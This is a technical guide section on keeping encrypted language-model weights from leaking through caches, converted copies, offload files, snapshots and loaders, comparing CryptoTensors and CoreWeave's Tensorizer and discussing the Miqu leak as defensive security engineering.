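Some caches store the results of compilation without the weights. When PyTorch compiles a model with `torch.compile`, it generates code that normally takes the weights as inputs rather than containing them. PyTorch usually keeps this code in a temporary folder named after the user, and setting `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` changes the location.

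vLLM builds on this system. Its compile cache is normally in `~/.cache/vllm/torch_compile_cache` and stays there between starts. Setting `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT` moves it, and `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1` turns it off. TensorRT's timing cache, which records how fast different pieces of GPU code ran, and the runtime cache for ONNX Runtime's *NVIDIA TensorRT RTX Execution Provider*, which stores compiled GPU code, are also of this kind.

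These caches can still reveal the shape and arrangement of a model's layers, which some owners want to keep secret. Only the server's account should be able to write to the compile cache folder. The server runs code from this folder, so anyone else who can write to it may be able to run their own code inside the server, where the decrypted weights are.

PyTorch's AOTInductor compiles a model ahead of time into a package, usually a `.pt2` file, that another program can run without the original Python code. Like a TensorRT engine, the package includes the weights by default, in its compiled library. Recent versions can leave them out through the `aot_inductor.package_constants_in_so` option, and the application then supplies them when it loads the package. The developer chooses where to save the package and often copies it to many machines, so it can spread further than a cache.

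An operator who doesn't know what a cache contains can check its size first. Even at two bits per weight, a full copy of Qwen3-32B takes up 8.2 GB, so a 200 MB cache can't hold the model. The operator can test a larger cache by removing the original model and its key, then trying to start the server from the cache. If the server answers requests normally, the weights are in the cache.

### Converted, merged and sharded copies

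People also make derived copies on purpose, often to prepare a model for serving. To use a model with llama.cpp, for example, they first convert its safetensors files to GGUF, which stores the weights and settings in one file. If the model is in a local folder, the conversion script normally saves the GGUF file there.

The next step is usually quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits each, the 32.8 billion weights of Qwen3-32B would take up 16.4 GB, a quarter of their original size. The quantized file must also store scaling factors, which the software uses to turn the small numbers back into approximate weights. If each group of 32 weights shares one 16-bit factor, this adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to about 18.5 GB. The 19.8 GB file from ggml-org averages 4.8 bits per weight, probably because it also keeps some weights at higher precision.

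A person who converts an encrypted model this way could easily end up with three plaintext copies: the decrypted original (65.5 GB), a 16-bit GGUF file of about the same size, and the 4-bit file. They want only the 4-bit file, but the other two often remain because nothing in the process deletes them. The 4-bit file needs as much protection as the original. It is also easier to steal, since it fits on a cheap USB stick and sending it out wouldn't trigger an alarm set at 50 GB of outgoing traffic.

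Merging an adapter creates another full-size copy. An adapter is a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. In the common LoRA method, training leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns two narrow matrices, B and A. The software then uses

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a scaling factor. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, and narrow matrices of width 16, the adapter has 163,840 numbers where the full matrix has 26.2 million. A company may carefully encrypt this small adapter and then merge it into the base model for speed, which writes 65.5 GB of new plaintext weights for a model the size of Qwen3-32B. If the base model is public, anyone with the merged copy can subtract W from W′ and recover the adapter's effect, apart from small rounding errors. Many servers, including vLLM, can load the adapter separately,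 which is a little slower but avoids the merged file.

Sharding splits a model's weights among several files so that each GPU's process reads only its own share. vLLM can save a sharded copy to a folder the operator chooses, which makes later starts faster. With four GPUs, each share of the example model is about 16.4 GB. One share alone isn't a working model, but the operator typically keeps all four in the same folder.

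None of these tools has a hidden default location that an operator could turn off. The best control is to convert the weights once in a protected place, encrypt the result as carefully as the original, and deliver that copy to the servers so they don't need to convert anything. If a conversion has to happen on the serving machine, it should run on a scratch disk encrypted with a throwaway key, and a script should copy only the encrypted result elsewhere.

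### The leaked Mistral model

A leak in January 2024 gives some idea of the value of a quantized copy. On about 28 January, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mistral had built that model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

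miqudev's upload, *miqu-1-70b*, contained GGUF files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 GB, so the largest file was about a third of the full size and the smallest less than a fifth.

The quantized model worked very well for its time. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest openly released model, in most early tests, and that only GPT-4 scored higher in one benchmark. Enthusiasts ran these tests within days of the leak, so the exact rankings are unreliable, but the model was clearly usable for real work.

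Another user soon converted the leaked weights back to a 16-bit format, which couldn't restore the lost precision but made the model easier to use with tools for training and merging. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* lists that version as one of two models whose layers its creator combined into a larger one.

Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", and the person who leaked it worked for a customer. Nothing Mistral confirmed suggests that the files came from a cache. The watermark might help identify the source of a leak, but it did not prevent this one. The files were still online when VentureBeat published its article. Instead of demanding their removal, Mensch jokingly asked the uploader for attribution.

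### Disk offload

When a model is too large for the available memory, some software keeps part of it on disk while the server runs. Hugging Face's Accelerate library can fill the GPU first, then ordinary memory, and put the rest on disk. If the GPU and ordinary memory each have room for 24 GB of weights, about 17.5 GB of the example model would end up on disk.

Accelerate normally writes each of these weights to its own file in an offload folder, along with an index of names and shapes. The developer usually chooses the folder. If the model is in safetensors format, recent versions of the Transformers library can skip this copy and read the weights from the original files as needed. That saves space, but the decrypted originals must stay in place as long as the server runs.

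DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for running and training large models, can move weights to an NVMe drive, a type of fast SSD, but only if the configuration file enables parameter offloading to NVMe. The default path is `/local_nvme`, and the setting `nvme_path` changes it. A server can then keep the complete model on the drive and load one layer at a time.

Plaintext weights offloaded to disk can't be deleted after loading, because the server reads them again for each new token. They stay on the disk for as long as the server runs, and may remain after a crash. Buying more memory or using a smaller version of the model avoids the need to offload. Otherwise, the offload folder belongs on a scratch disk encrypted with a throwaway key. Encryption slows down the reads, which matters more here than at startup because the server waits for the disk the whole time it is generating output.

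### Snapshots for fast starts

Starting a large model can take several minutes, even with fast storage, because the server also has to compile code and prepare the GPU. Some platforms therefore start the server once, save its running state, and restore that state whenever they need another server. On NVIDIA GPUs, cuda-checkpoint can copy the GPU's memory into the program's ordinary memory. CRIU, an open-source tool for saving running Linux programs, then writes that memory to files.

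A snapshot made after the model has loaded contains the weights. For Qwen3-32B at 16 bits, they take up at least 65.5 GB, spread over memory images that don't look like a model folder. Extracting the weights takes more skill than copying a safetensors file, but a thief with the right hardware may be able to restore the whole server and use it. The snapshot may also contain text from users' requests, and the model key if the server still had it in memory.

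A server restored from a snapshot doesn't need the model key, because its weights are already decrypted. Withdrawing the key, perhaps because of a security flaw in the old software, therefore doesn't stop anyone from starting that software from a snapshot. The owner has to encrypt the snapshot under a separate key and release that key only after attestation, as with the model key.

CRIU stores its files wherever the user chooses. When an administrator asks Kubernetes to save a running container, kubelet by default puts the archive in `/var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints` on the machine, and someone has to delete it later. Restricting who can make such requests is important because a single request can write weights that a server kept only in memory to a large file on disk.

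A platform can take the snapshot without weights and still keep most of the benefit. Level 2 of vLLM's sleep mode discards the weights from memory but keeps the program ready to continue. A snapshot taken then should be much smaller, and the restored server can fetch and decrypt the weights as usual. Loading them takes extra time, but the server doesn't have to repeat its other preparation. Freed memory may still contain some of the weights, so the operator should search a test snapshot for known weights.

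### Controls for each kind of copy

Putting the server account's home folder on a scratch disk with a throwaway key protects the Hugging Face and vLLM caches without separate settings for each. It doesn't protect files in the working directory or in `/tmp`, and every restart begins with empty caches. If rebuilding an engine takes too long, the operator can keep the cache on a disk with a persistent key, as long as the guest receives that key only after attestation.

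| Artifact | Contains weights? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face download cache | Yes, in plaintext unless the owner encrypted them | Upload only ciphertext; move the cache with `HF_HOME`; delete old versions |
| Xet chunk cache | Yes, in pieces | Leave it off; delete pieces from older versions |
| Xet shard cache | No | None needed for the weights |
| TensorRT engine | Yes, by default | Encrypt the file, or build a weight-stripped engine |
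| Weight-stripped engine | Very few | Refit from memory; don't save the full engine |
| ONNX Runtime engine cache | Yes, by default | Leave it off, or set a protected path and test the encryption |
| OpenVINO model cache | Yes, or a few with `OPTIMIZE_SIZE` on a GPU | Leave `cache_dir` unset, or use real encryption in the callbacks |
| AOTInductor package | Yes, by default | Leave the weights out, or encrypt the package |
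| PyTorch and vLLM compile caches | Normally no | Allow only the server's account to write there |
| GGUF and other quantized files | Yes, at lower precision | Convert in a protected place and encrypt the result |
| Merged model | Yes | Load the adapter separately, or encrypt the merged copy |
| Sharded model | Yes, across all the files | Encrypt every share |
| Accelerate or DeepSpeed offload files | Yes, some or all | Add memory, or use a scratch disk with a throwaway key |
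| Snapshot of a loaded server | Yes | Take it without weights, or encrypt it and require attestation |

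## Decrypting weights in process memory

An application can avoid writing a decrypted model file if its loader accepts a model from memory. The application reads the ciphertext, decrypts it into a buffer (a block of its own memory), and passes the loader this buffer instead of a file path. The application never creates a readable model folder, so nobody has to delete one, and ordinary backup tools find only ciphertext.

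### Loading from a buffer or a stream

OpenVINO supports this directly. A model in its own format has two files, `model.xml` for the structure and `model.bin` for the weights. The security guide from OpenVINO gives this procedure:

1. The application opens the two encrypted files and gets the password, which the user supplies in the guide's sample.
2. It decrypts each file into a temporary buffer.
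3. It passes both buffers to the `read_model` method, which builds the model from them.

OpenVINO leaves decryption and authentication to the developer, who has to add them with a tool such as OpenSSL. The sample has only a placeholder function for decryption. The guide suggests using Intel SGX, which isolates part of a program's memory, to protect the decryption secrets and bind them to one device.

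The model that `read_model` returns normally refers to the weights in the temporary buffer instead of copying them, so the application can't wipe the buffer right after the call. The application should leave OpenVINO's compiled cache off or encrypt it.

The guide has a separate sample for precompiled encrypted models, which opens the compiled file as an ordinary file and passes it to `import_model` without decrypting it. A developer has to add decryption in memory, because decrypting to a file first would create the unencrypted copy that encryption is meant to prevent.

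In *Encrypt a model*, from the game engine Unity, the application opens the encrypted file, wraps it in a stream (a source that a program reads in order) that decrypts with AES, and passes the stream to `ModelLoader.Load`. The loader receives plaintext in small pieces as it reads, so the application needs no separate buffer for the whole decrypted file. Unity warns that some stream types, including the one that holds its data in memory, may not support models over 2 GB.

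The sample code for saving the encrypted model opens the output path without first emptying any file already there. If a developer encrypts a model over a longer plaintext file of the same name, the end of the old file remains readable after the ciphertext. Opening the file with `FileMode.Create` avoids this.

### Loaders that accept only a path

Decrypting weights in process memory doesn't work if the loader accepts only a file path, as Triton's backends do. OpenVINO has the same problem with ONNX models over 2 GB, which have to keep their weights in separate files that OpenVINO can't read from memory. The developer can convert such a model to OpenVINO's own format before encrypting it.

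On Linux, an application can partly work around loaders that accept only a file path by calling `memfd_create`, which creates a file that exists only in memory and has no name in any folder. The application writes the decrypted weights to this file and gives the loader a path such as `/proc/self/fd/5`, where 5 is the number of the open file. The loader can then read the file or map it into memory as usual.

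An in-memory file of this kind is harder to leave behind than a file in tmpfs. It behaves like a deleted file that is still in use, so it disappears after a crash and backup tools won't normally find it. However, root and many programs under the same account can still open it through `/proc`. The kernel can also move the file's contents to swap, and the noswap mount option isn't available for it, so swap has to be off or encrypted. It needs as much memory as a copy in tmpfs.

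For a model split into 17 weight files, the application can create a folder of symbolic links with the usual file names, each pointing to one in-memory file. Links through `/proc/self` work only in a process that has inherited the open files, so the program that decrypts the model has to start the server itself. A server that launches a separate process for each GPU may not pass the open files on. Some loaders may also follow a link and reject the target file because it lacks the expected extension, so an operator has to test this with the actual server.

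### The CryptoTensors format

Many servers load safetensors files through the same library, so replacing that library can add decryption to all of them at once. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *CryptoTensors*, extending safetensors with encryption and building a library with the same functions as the original.

The file keeps the usual structure of a header followed by tensor data, and the header stays readable. A random key encrypts each tensor, normally with AES-GCM, and a master key encrypts ("wraps") all the tensor keys. The header gains four fields:

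- `__crypto_keys__` identifies the master key and the signing key, and gives places to fetch them from, such as a local file, a web address or a key broker. It contains no secret keys.
- `__encryption__` holds each tensor's wrapped key, its initialization vector (IV, a value that must not repeat under the same key), and its authentication tag, a short value that reveals any change to the ciphertext.
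- `__policy__` holds rules about where the model may run.
- `__signature__` holds a digital signature over the rest of the header.

Because the IVs and tags are in the header, each encrypted tensor has the same length as the original and keeps its offset within the tensor data. A loader can therefore find and decrypt one tensor without reading the others. Encryption adds only 178 KB to the file for Qwen3-32B, which has 707 tensors.

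Because the offsets are unchanged, the ordinary safetensors library can open an encrypted file without an error and return the ciphertext as if it were weights. A server with the wrong library installed might start normally and produce nonsense.

Loading works as follows:

1. The library reads the header and looks for `__crypto_keys__`. Without that field, it treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
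2. It fetches the signing key and checks the header's signature.
3. It checks the local rules, which may require a particular device or an attestation report.
4. It fetches the master key. A remote key broker first checks the header's signature itself and applies its own set of rules.
5. When the server first asks for a tensor, the library decrypts that tensor and keeps the result in memory. Later requests for the same tensor use the stored result.

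Step 2 is somewhat suspect because the library uses the header to find the key that verifies the header. An attacker could write a new header, sign it, and point it to their own signing key. The signature helps only if the operator decides in advance which signers to trust.

The local rules are also weaker than the remote ones. Someone who controls the machine and has the master key can run a modified library that doesn't enforce the local rules, whereas a key broker can withhold the key.

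Decryption on first access saves time when a process needs only some of the tensors. It helps less when several GPUs each need a slice of every tensor, because the library decrypts the whole tensor even if the server requests only a slice. With four processes, each might decrypt nearly the entire model.

### What the tests measured

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) on a server with 512 GB of memory. They loaded each model in the vLLM inference server from ordinary safetensors files and from fully encrypted ones. The last column is calculated from their load times.

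| Model | Ordinary load | Encrypted load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.34 s | 2.07 s | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.54 s | 5.65 s | 10.5 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.10 s | 11.9 s | 10.8 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.73 s | 27.1 s | 15.6 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.08 s | 61.9 s | 20.1 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.64 s | 111.9 s | 14.6 times |

These slowdowns average about 13-fold, but Zhu and colleagues report an average of about 8-fold. The load times in their text, 3.5 seconds for the smallest encrypted model and nearly 100 seconds for the largest, don't match their results table either. Perhaps the text describes an earlier set of runs. The table is the better guide because it gives every measurement.

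Once the 32B model had loaded, encryption had almost no effect on generation speed. vLLM produced 43.1 tokens per second with the ordinary files and 42.9 with the encrypted ones. This is expected, since the accelerator works with the same decrypted weights in both cases.

Most of the extra loading time came from copying data. Loading a tensor of about 300 MiB in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds, of which the library spent 0.185 seconds copying the encrypted data into a buffer, 0.055 seconds decrypting it, and 0.168 seconds turning the result into a Python object. At that decryption speed, all 65.5 GB of Qwen3-32B would take about 12 seconds, so much of the slowdown comes from this early implementation rather than from encryption itself.

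The copies also took up memory. In a test that read every tensor of the 32B model with PyTorch, peak memory tripled from about 60 GiB to 181 GiB. In vLLM, however, peak CPU memory stayed near 12.5 GiB with or without encryption, probably because vLLM releases each tensor after moving it to the accelerator. Measuring memory use with the actual server would show an operator whether it needs more memory.

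Saving the 32B model from PyTorch took 150 seconds with encryption and 77 seconds without. The owner has to encrypt each version only once.

### Why the slowdown figures mislead

The ordinary load times are too fast for the 7,200 rpm hard disk that Zhu and colleagues describe. Such a disk reads perhaps 0.25 GB per second, so loading Qwen3-32B should take over four minutes. vLLM loaded it in 7.6 seconds, or about 8.6 GB per second.

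The page cache is the likely explanation. The researchers ran each benchmark 20 times on a server with enough memory to keep all six models cached, so after the first run the kernel could supply the files from memory. The paper doesn't mention clearing the cache between runs.

A new server normally reads the model from storage, which is slow, so encryption increases the total loading time by a smaller proportion. If reading takes 66 seconds, as in the earlier timeline, and simply adds to the measured times, an ordinary load takes about 73 seconds and an encrypted one about 177. The encrypted load then takes 2.4 times as long, compared with 14.6 times without the reading time. With the hard disk, the ratio would be about 1.4. A library that decrypts one part of the model while reading the next could lower the ratio further.

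Loading is also only part of startup. After loading the 32B model, vLLM took another 218 seconds to produce its first token, probably because it had to compile code and prepare the accelerator. Even with cached files, startup took 226 seconds without encryption and 330 seconds with it, which is 46% longer. The extra 104 seconds per start is more useful for planning than any of the ratios.

### The 2026 library

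A newer library based on the paper, CryptoTensors (2026), avoids some of the copying. Version 0.2.3 divides each tensor into 2 MiB chunks. According to its source code, several threads read the chunks straight into one buffer and decrypt them there. The library can then share that buffer with Python 3.11 or later without copying it again. This should be much faster than the original, but the project's documentation gives no benchmarks.

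The paper and the format description in the CryptoTensors documentation both show a readable header, although another line on the same documentation page says the library encrypts the entire header. An owner who wants to hide the number and size of a model's layers shouldn't rely on this format.

The library can replace the master key without re-encrypting the weights, because it only has to wrap the tensor keys again. Kura has to encrypt the whole model again when the password changes. However, old copies of the file still open with the old master key, and anyone who has already extracted the tensor keys can decrypt the new file too. After a leak, the owner should encrypt the weights again with new tensor keys and accept that the leaked version can no longer be protected.

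To use encrypted files without changing the server's code, the operator removes the original safetensors package and installs a replacement under the same name. The replacement handles both the keys and the plaintext weights, so the operator should pin an exact version and review it like any other security software. The replacement can also read keys from files or environment variables, but if a key file is on the same disk as the encrypted weights, anyone who steals the disk can decrypt them.

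Preparing the encrypted model can also leave files behind. KoalaVault's *Koava*, which converts safetensors files to CryptoTensors, automatically backs them up before encrypting them. The backup presumably contains the plaintext model, so the owner needs to find it and delete or protect it.

### Encrypting only some of the tensors

CryptoTensors lets the owner encrypt selected tensors and leave the rest readable. When Zhu and colleagues encrypted a randomly chosen 10% of Qwen3-8B's 399 tensors, saving the model took about 5% longer. They suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model, which they say gives strong confidentiality with little overhead.

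The experiment supports the claim about overhead but didn't test confidentiality, since nobody tried to use or repair a partly encrypted model. The share of tensors encrypted is also a poor measure of how much of the model is hidden, because tensors differ in size. Each of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B has 11 tensors, and four of these are short vectors with very few weights.

Zhu and colleagues support partial encryption by citing research on pruning and quantization, which found that a small fraction of weights accounts for most of a model's predictive power. Removing those weights can ruin a model, but they may not be hard to replace. An attacker who has most of the model could put new values in the missing tensors and train only those, which might take far less compute than training a model from scratch.

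Models fine-tuned from public weights are the most exposed, because an attacker can download the public model and use its tensors in place of the encrypted ones. If fine-tuning changed every tensor slightly and the owner encrypted a tenth of them, the attacker has nine tenths of the fine-tuned tensors and close substitutes for the rest. The combined model may work nearly as well as the private one.

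The owner can close this gap by comparing the model with its public base and encrypting every tensor that differs. Beyond the public weights, the attacker then learns only which tensors the owner changed. This works well if fine-tuning changed only a few matrices. After ordinary full fine-tuning, nearly every tensor differs, so the owner has to encrypt nearly everything.

An owner who still wants to encrypt only part of the model can test the attack first by replacing the encrypted tensors with public or random ones, training the resulting model briefly, and comparing it with the original. Even if the retrained model performs poorly, a better-funded attacker might succeed.

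Partial encryption also weakens protection against tampering. The signature covers the header, which contains tags only for the encrypted tensors. Someone who can edit the file can therefore change the weights in an unencrypted tensor without invalidating the signature.

Partial encryption therefore seems a poor choice for most owners. A library that avoids the unnecessary copies should decrypt the whole 32B model in about 12 seconds, so encrypting only part of it would save little time.

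### Checking the weights before using them

Encryption hides weights, but some methods don't detect changes. AES in counter mode (AES-CTR) is a simple example. It uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits K and combines them with the plaintext P:

C = P ⊕ K

Here ⊕ (exclusive or) flips the bits of P wherever K has a 1. If someone flips a bit of the ciphertext C, decryption flips the same bit of the weights and reports no error. An attacker who knows a piece of the plaintext P can replace it with chosen values P′, because C ⊕ P ⊕ P′ decrypts to P′. If the model was fine-tuned from public weights, the attacker may know some tensors exactly, because fine-tuning left them unchanged.

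AES-GCM lets an application detect altered data by adding a tag that only someone with the key can compute. The application should check the tag before any other code uses the decrypted data. Otherwise, altered data could reach the model parser, where a bug might let an attacker run code inside the server. Unity's sample stores an IV but no tag, so its loader parses the decrypted data without this check.

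Checking first means that the plaintext has to wait somewhere until the check is complete. If one tag covers the entire model, the application needs a buffer for the entire model. A single AES-GCM operation also has a limit of about 64 GiB, which Qwen3-32B only just meets and a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits exceeds. Smaller units solve both problems. For Qwen3-32B, the options compare like this:

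| Unit with its own tag | Plaintext waiting for a check | Number of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 65.5 GB | 1 |
| Weight file | Up to about 4 GB | 17 |
| Tensor | Up to 1.6 GB | 707 |
| 2 MiB chunk | 2 MiB per thread | About 31,000 |

With small chunks, an attacker might try to rearrange chunks that are individually valid. CryptoTensors prevents this by deriving each chunk's IV from its position. The first eight bytes come from a random value for the tensor, and the last four increase by one with each chunk. A chunk in the wrong place gets the wrong IV and fails its check. *Vault Cryptography* describes a similar defence in Cryptomator, a file encryption program, where each tag also authenticates the chunk number. The application also has to detect missing chunks, which it can do in CryptoTensors because the signed header gives each tensor's size and lists a tag for every chunk.

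The 2026 library still holds a complete tensor in memory, because it releases the tensor only after every chunk has passed its check. The buffer can reach 1.6 GB for Qwen3-32B, whose largest tensor has 151,936 rows and 5,120 columns. A loader could instead release each chunk as soon as that chunk passes, as long as the server waits for all of them to pass before it answers requests.

### What is still readable in memory

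The decrypted weights stay in the server's memory at least until they reach the GPU. If the server runs the model on the CPU, they stay there as long as the model is loaded. Thistle warns that any program with enough privilege can copy them through the kernel's file for a process's memory, the debugging interface ptrace, or `/dev/mem`, which gives access to physical memory.

Core dumps and swap can still write the weights to disk, so the operator should turn off core dumps for the server and turn off or encrypt swap. The server should also run under an account that no other program uses.

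Freed memory may contain weights too. CryptoTensors wipes each tensor key on release, but it keeps the decrypted weights in an ordinary buffer that it doesn't wipe. The kernel's `init_on_free` option zeroes memory returned to the kernel, but not memory that the server process keeps for reuse.

The keys may be a better target than the weights. A 256-bit master key is only 32 bytes long, so an intruder can send it out of a network far less noticeably than 65.5 GB of weights. Zhu and colleagues say an owner can safely distribute a CryptoTensors file through public model hubs. Their threat model assumes an attacker who has the file but not the keys, and it leaves key distribution out of scope. If the ciphertext is public, an attacker who steals the master key can decrypt the whole model without setting off an alarm for large transfers. The owner of a valuable model therefore has good reason to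 keep the ciphertext private as well, and the server should wipe the master key as soon as it has unwrapped the tensor keys.

### Thistle's protected buffer for edge devices

Thistle describes a design that restricts which programs on an edge device can read the decrypted model. It uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that runs a small "secure world" apart from the normal operating system. OP-TEE, an open-source system for the secure world, stores the decryption key. Loading a model takes four steps:

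1. A loader program passes the encrypted model to an application in the secure world.
2. That application decrypts the model with AES-256-CTR, so the loader never holds the plaintext.
3. The plaintext goes into a buffer that a Linux kernel module controls.
4. The inference program opens the buffer as `/dev/secure-mem` and maps it read-only. The kernel module first checks that the program has a valid signature.

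The buffer looks like an ordinary file to the inference program, so this design could suit loaders that require a file path but need only one file. Unlike a file from `memfd_create`, the buffer has an access control that checks the program as well as the account.

The decrypted weights are still in the normal world, though, and the design depends on the Linux kernel to guard them. Thistle says the device needs secure boot and dm-verity to ensure that it starts approved software and that nobody has altered the system partition. It also needs forced module signing to keep unapproved code out of the kernel, kernel lockdown to stop even root from reading kernel memory, and the strictest ptrace setting to stop programs from attaching to each other as debuggers. Without these protections, according to Thistle, a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check.

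Thistle labels its usage example "hypothetical" and gives no performance figures. AES-CTR can't detect changes to the ciphertext, and Thistle's description mentions no authentication tag, so the design also needs a signature check like the one Thistle offers for one of its boards. If the signed inference program copies the weights from the protected buffer into its own memory, as many loaders do, the kernel module doesn't control access to that copy, and a bug in the program could expose it.

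## Streaming weights to the GPU without a local file

When a model runs on a GPU, its weights only pass through CPU memory, so a loader can read the model from storage in pieces, copy each piece to the GPU, and reuse the same small area of CPU memory for the next one. The server doesn't need a local model file or a CPU buffer large enough for the whole model.

People use "streaming to the GPU" for three designs, which differ in where the weights become readable:

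| Design | What the storage holds | What CPU memory holds during loading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming plaintext | Weights the storage service can read | Plaintext, a piece at a time | Run:ai Model Streamer |
| Decrypting on the CPU in transit | Ciphertext | Plaintext, a piece at a time | Tensorizer with encryption |
| Decrypting on the GPU | Ciphertext | Only ciphertext | Proposals |

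Streaming plaintext leaves no model file on the server's disk, but anyone with permission to read the storage can copy the model. CoreWeave (2025), a cloud company, offers stricter storage encryption called SSE-C, in which customers keep their own keys and supply one with each request. Someone who steals only the storage permissions can't read the weights. However, CoreWeave's service still decrypts the weights, so it handles both the key and the plaintext during every download.

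Some descriptions of streaming omit that the weights pass through CPU memory. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of startup times in the vLLM inference server, says CoreWeave's Tensorizer loads tensors onto the GPU without staging them on the CPU. But CoreWeave says Tensorizer holds one tensor at a time in memory on the way to the GPU. On an ordinary machine, the host operator can read that memory.

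### How Tensorizer loads a model

Tensorizer is an open-source library for PyTorch models. Loading works like this:

1. The owner loads the model once and serializes it, which means writing all its tensors to a single file. The metadata at the start of the file gives each tensor's name, type, shape and position.
2. The owner puts the file on a web server or in S3-compatible storage.
3. The inference server creates the model's structure without filling in any weights.
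4. Tensorizer opens the file over HTTP or S3 and reads the metadata.
5. It reads a tensor into a buffer in CPU memory and, if the file is encrypted, decrypts it there.
6. It copies the tensor to the GPU and reuses the buffer for another one.

According to CoreWeave's *Tensorizer*, the buffer is as large as the model's largest tensor. For Qwen3-32B, that is about 1.6 GB, compared with 65.5 GB for the whole model. Actual memory use can be higher. According to the project's *Changelog*, version 2.5.0 used one buffer for network streams, two for local files, and eight when it also checked hashes. Version 2.9.0 added several simultaneous readers. Operators can limit memory use by setting the number of readers to one, but the model then loads more slowly.

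Reusing the buffer also limits what remains in memory afterwards, because later tensors overwrite earlier ones. A single snapshot of CPU memory taken during loading would contain only part of the model. An intruder who controls the server process can still collect every tensor as it loads, or copy the weights back from the GPU after loading.

The `force_http` option in CoreWeave's Tensorizer switches an S3 connection from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP. The *Changelog* warns that this sends all the data in readable form, along with an access key if the bucket is private. Anyone who can watch the network traffic can then copy the model, unless its owner has encrypted the weights.

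CoreWeave's accelerated download address can also keep serving an old file. The documentation for version 2.5.0 of CoreWeave's *tensorizer* says that the cache doesn't detect when a customer replaces a file, and that the old copy expires 24 hours after the last download. If an owner uploads a plaintext model by mistake and then replaces it with an encrypted one under the same name, the plaintext version could stay in the cache indefinitely if servers download the file every few hours. CoreWeave recommends a new name for each version, but the owner would also have to stop all downloads of the old name and wait for the cached copy to expire. The instructions are from 2023, so a customer should check how the current service behaves.

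### Tensorizer's encryption

CoreWeave added encryption to tensorizer in version 2.7.0, released in December 2023. The encryption uses libsodium, an open-source cryptography library that the operator must install separately. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, the software splits each tensor into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypts each chunk with XSalsa20-Poly1305. XSalsa20 encrypts the weights much as AES-CTR does, and Poly1305 adds a tag used to detect changes.

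Tensorizer stores the tags apart from the weights, so the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext. This lets it decrypt a chunk in place while other processor cores work on other chunks and the download continues. The first CryptoTensors library spent most of its time making extra copies, which this design avoids.

CoreWeave recommends a random 256-bit key, which the owner has to save. The sample code writes it to a file called `tensor.key` in the working directory, so a developer who copies the sample may leave the key next to the encrypted model. Tensorizer can also derive a key from a passphrase with Argon2id, an algorithm designed to make guessing slow and memory-intensive. At the default setting, one guess takes about half a second and 256 MiB of memory on a 3.2 GHz processor. At the lowest setting, a guess takes about 0.05 milliseconds, so an attacker could try passphrases about 10,000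 times as fast.

The encryption covers only the weights. Tensor names, types, shapes and sizes stay readable, which is enough to work out the model's architecture. The file also contains hashes that anyone can recompute without a key. If these cover the decrypted weights, an attacker could compare them with hashes of a public model and see which tensors fine-tuning changed. An owner can check by encrypting the same model with two different keys. If the hashes in the two files match, they cover the decrypted weights.

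Tensorizer also gives limited protection against tampering. It checks each chunk's tag but doesn't authenticate the metadata or detect missing or rearranged chunks. Someone who can edit the stored file could therefore damage the model by swapping valid chunks, but they couldn't insert their own weights without the key. CryptoTensors detects these changes through its signed header and the position of each chunk.

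An owner can close most of this gap by signing a hash of the complete Tensorizer file. The server can compute the hash as it downloads the file and wait to answer requests until the hash matches. Tensorizer's code still reads the metadata before the check is complete. To avoid this, the guest can download the ciphertext, check it, and only then open it.

Tensorizer also rejects an unencrypted file when the server has requested decryption, so an attacker who controls the storage can't replace the encrypted model with a plaintext one. It rejects an encrypted file if the server hasn't supplied a key.

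### What Tensorizer's benchmarks measured

CoreWeave's *tensorizer 2.12.1* (2026) still reports measurements of version 2.5.0, from October 2023. The comparison included PyTorch's standard loading function, `torch.load`. The right-hand column shows how long the 61 GiB of Qwen3-32B would take to load at each median speed.

| Method, from local files | Median speed | Time for 61 GiB |
|---|---|---|
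| `torch.load` | About 1.9 GiB/s | 32 seconds |
| Tensorizer | 2.25 GiB/s | 27 seconds |
| Tensorizer, fastest mode | About 4.6 GiB/s | 13 seconds |

The documentation published with version 2.5.0 gives only 3.75 GiB/s for the fastest mode, and CoreWeave doesn't explain the difference. At that speed, the example model would take 16 seconds. The fastest mode has been permanently on since version 2.9.0.

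Over HTTP, all of Tensorizer's modes reached about 1 GiB per second on a network with a median speed of about 1.3 GiB per second. CoreWeave advertises about 5 GB per second on a faster network. An operator's network will probably affect loading speed more than the choice of mode.

None of these tests used encryption, because version 2.5.0 didn't have it. CoreWeave reports that the cipher alone runs at 31 GiB per second on about 26 processor cores, or roughly 1.2 GiB per second per core. At that rate, four cores could decrypt Qwen3-32B in about 13 seconds. If the download takes a minute, nearly all of the decryption can happen while the server waits for data. CoreWeave says the added delay is very small but gives no load times for an encrypted model, so an operator would need to measure them on the intended machine.

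### vLLM and the key file

vLLM supports Tensorizer directly, including its encryption. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* describes two steps. The owner runs a script that loads the model into vLLM and saves it in Tensorizer's format, then starts the server with `--load-format tensorizer`. The server can read the saved model from a local disk, a web server or S3.

The conversion script needs the plaintext model, so the owner should run it in a protected place, as with other conversions. The script can also save a LoRA adapter next to the model. To protect the adapter, the owner should check that its file is encrypted too, since a small adapter can contain most of what makes a fine-tuned model valuable.

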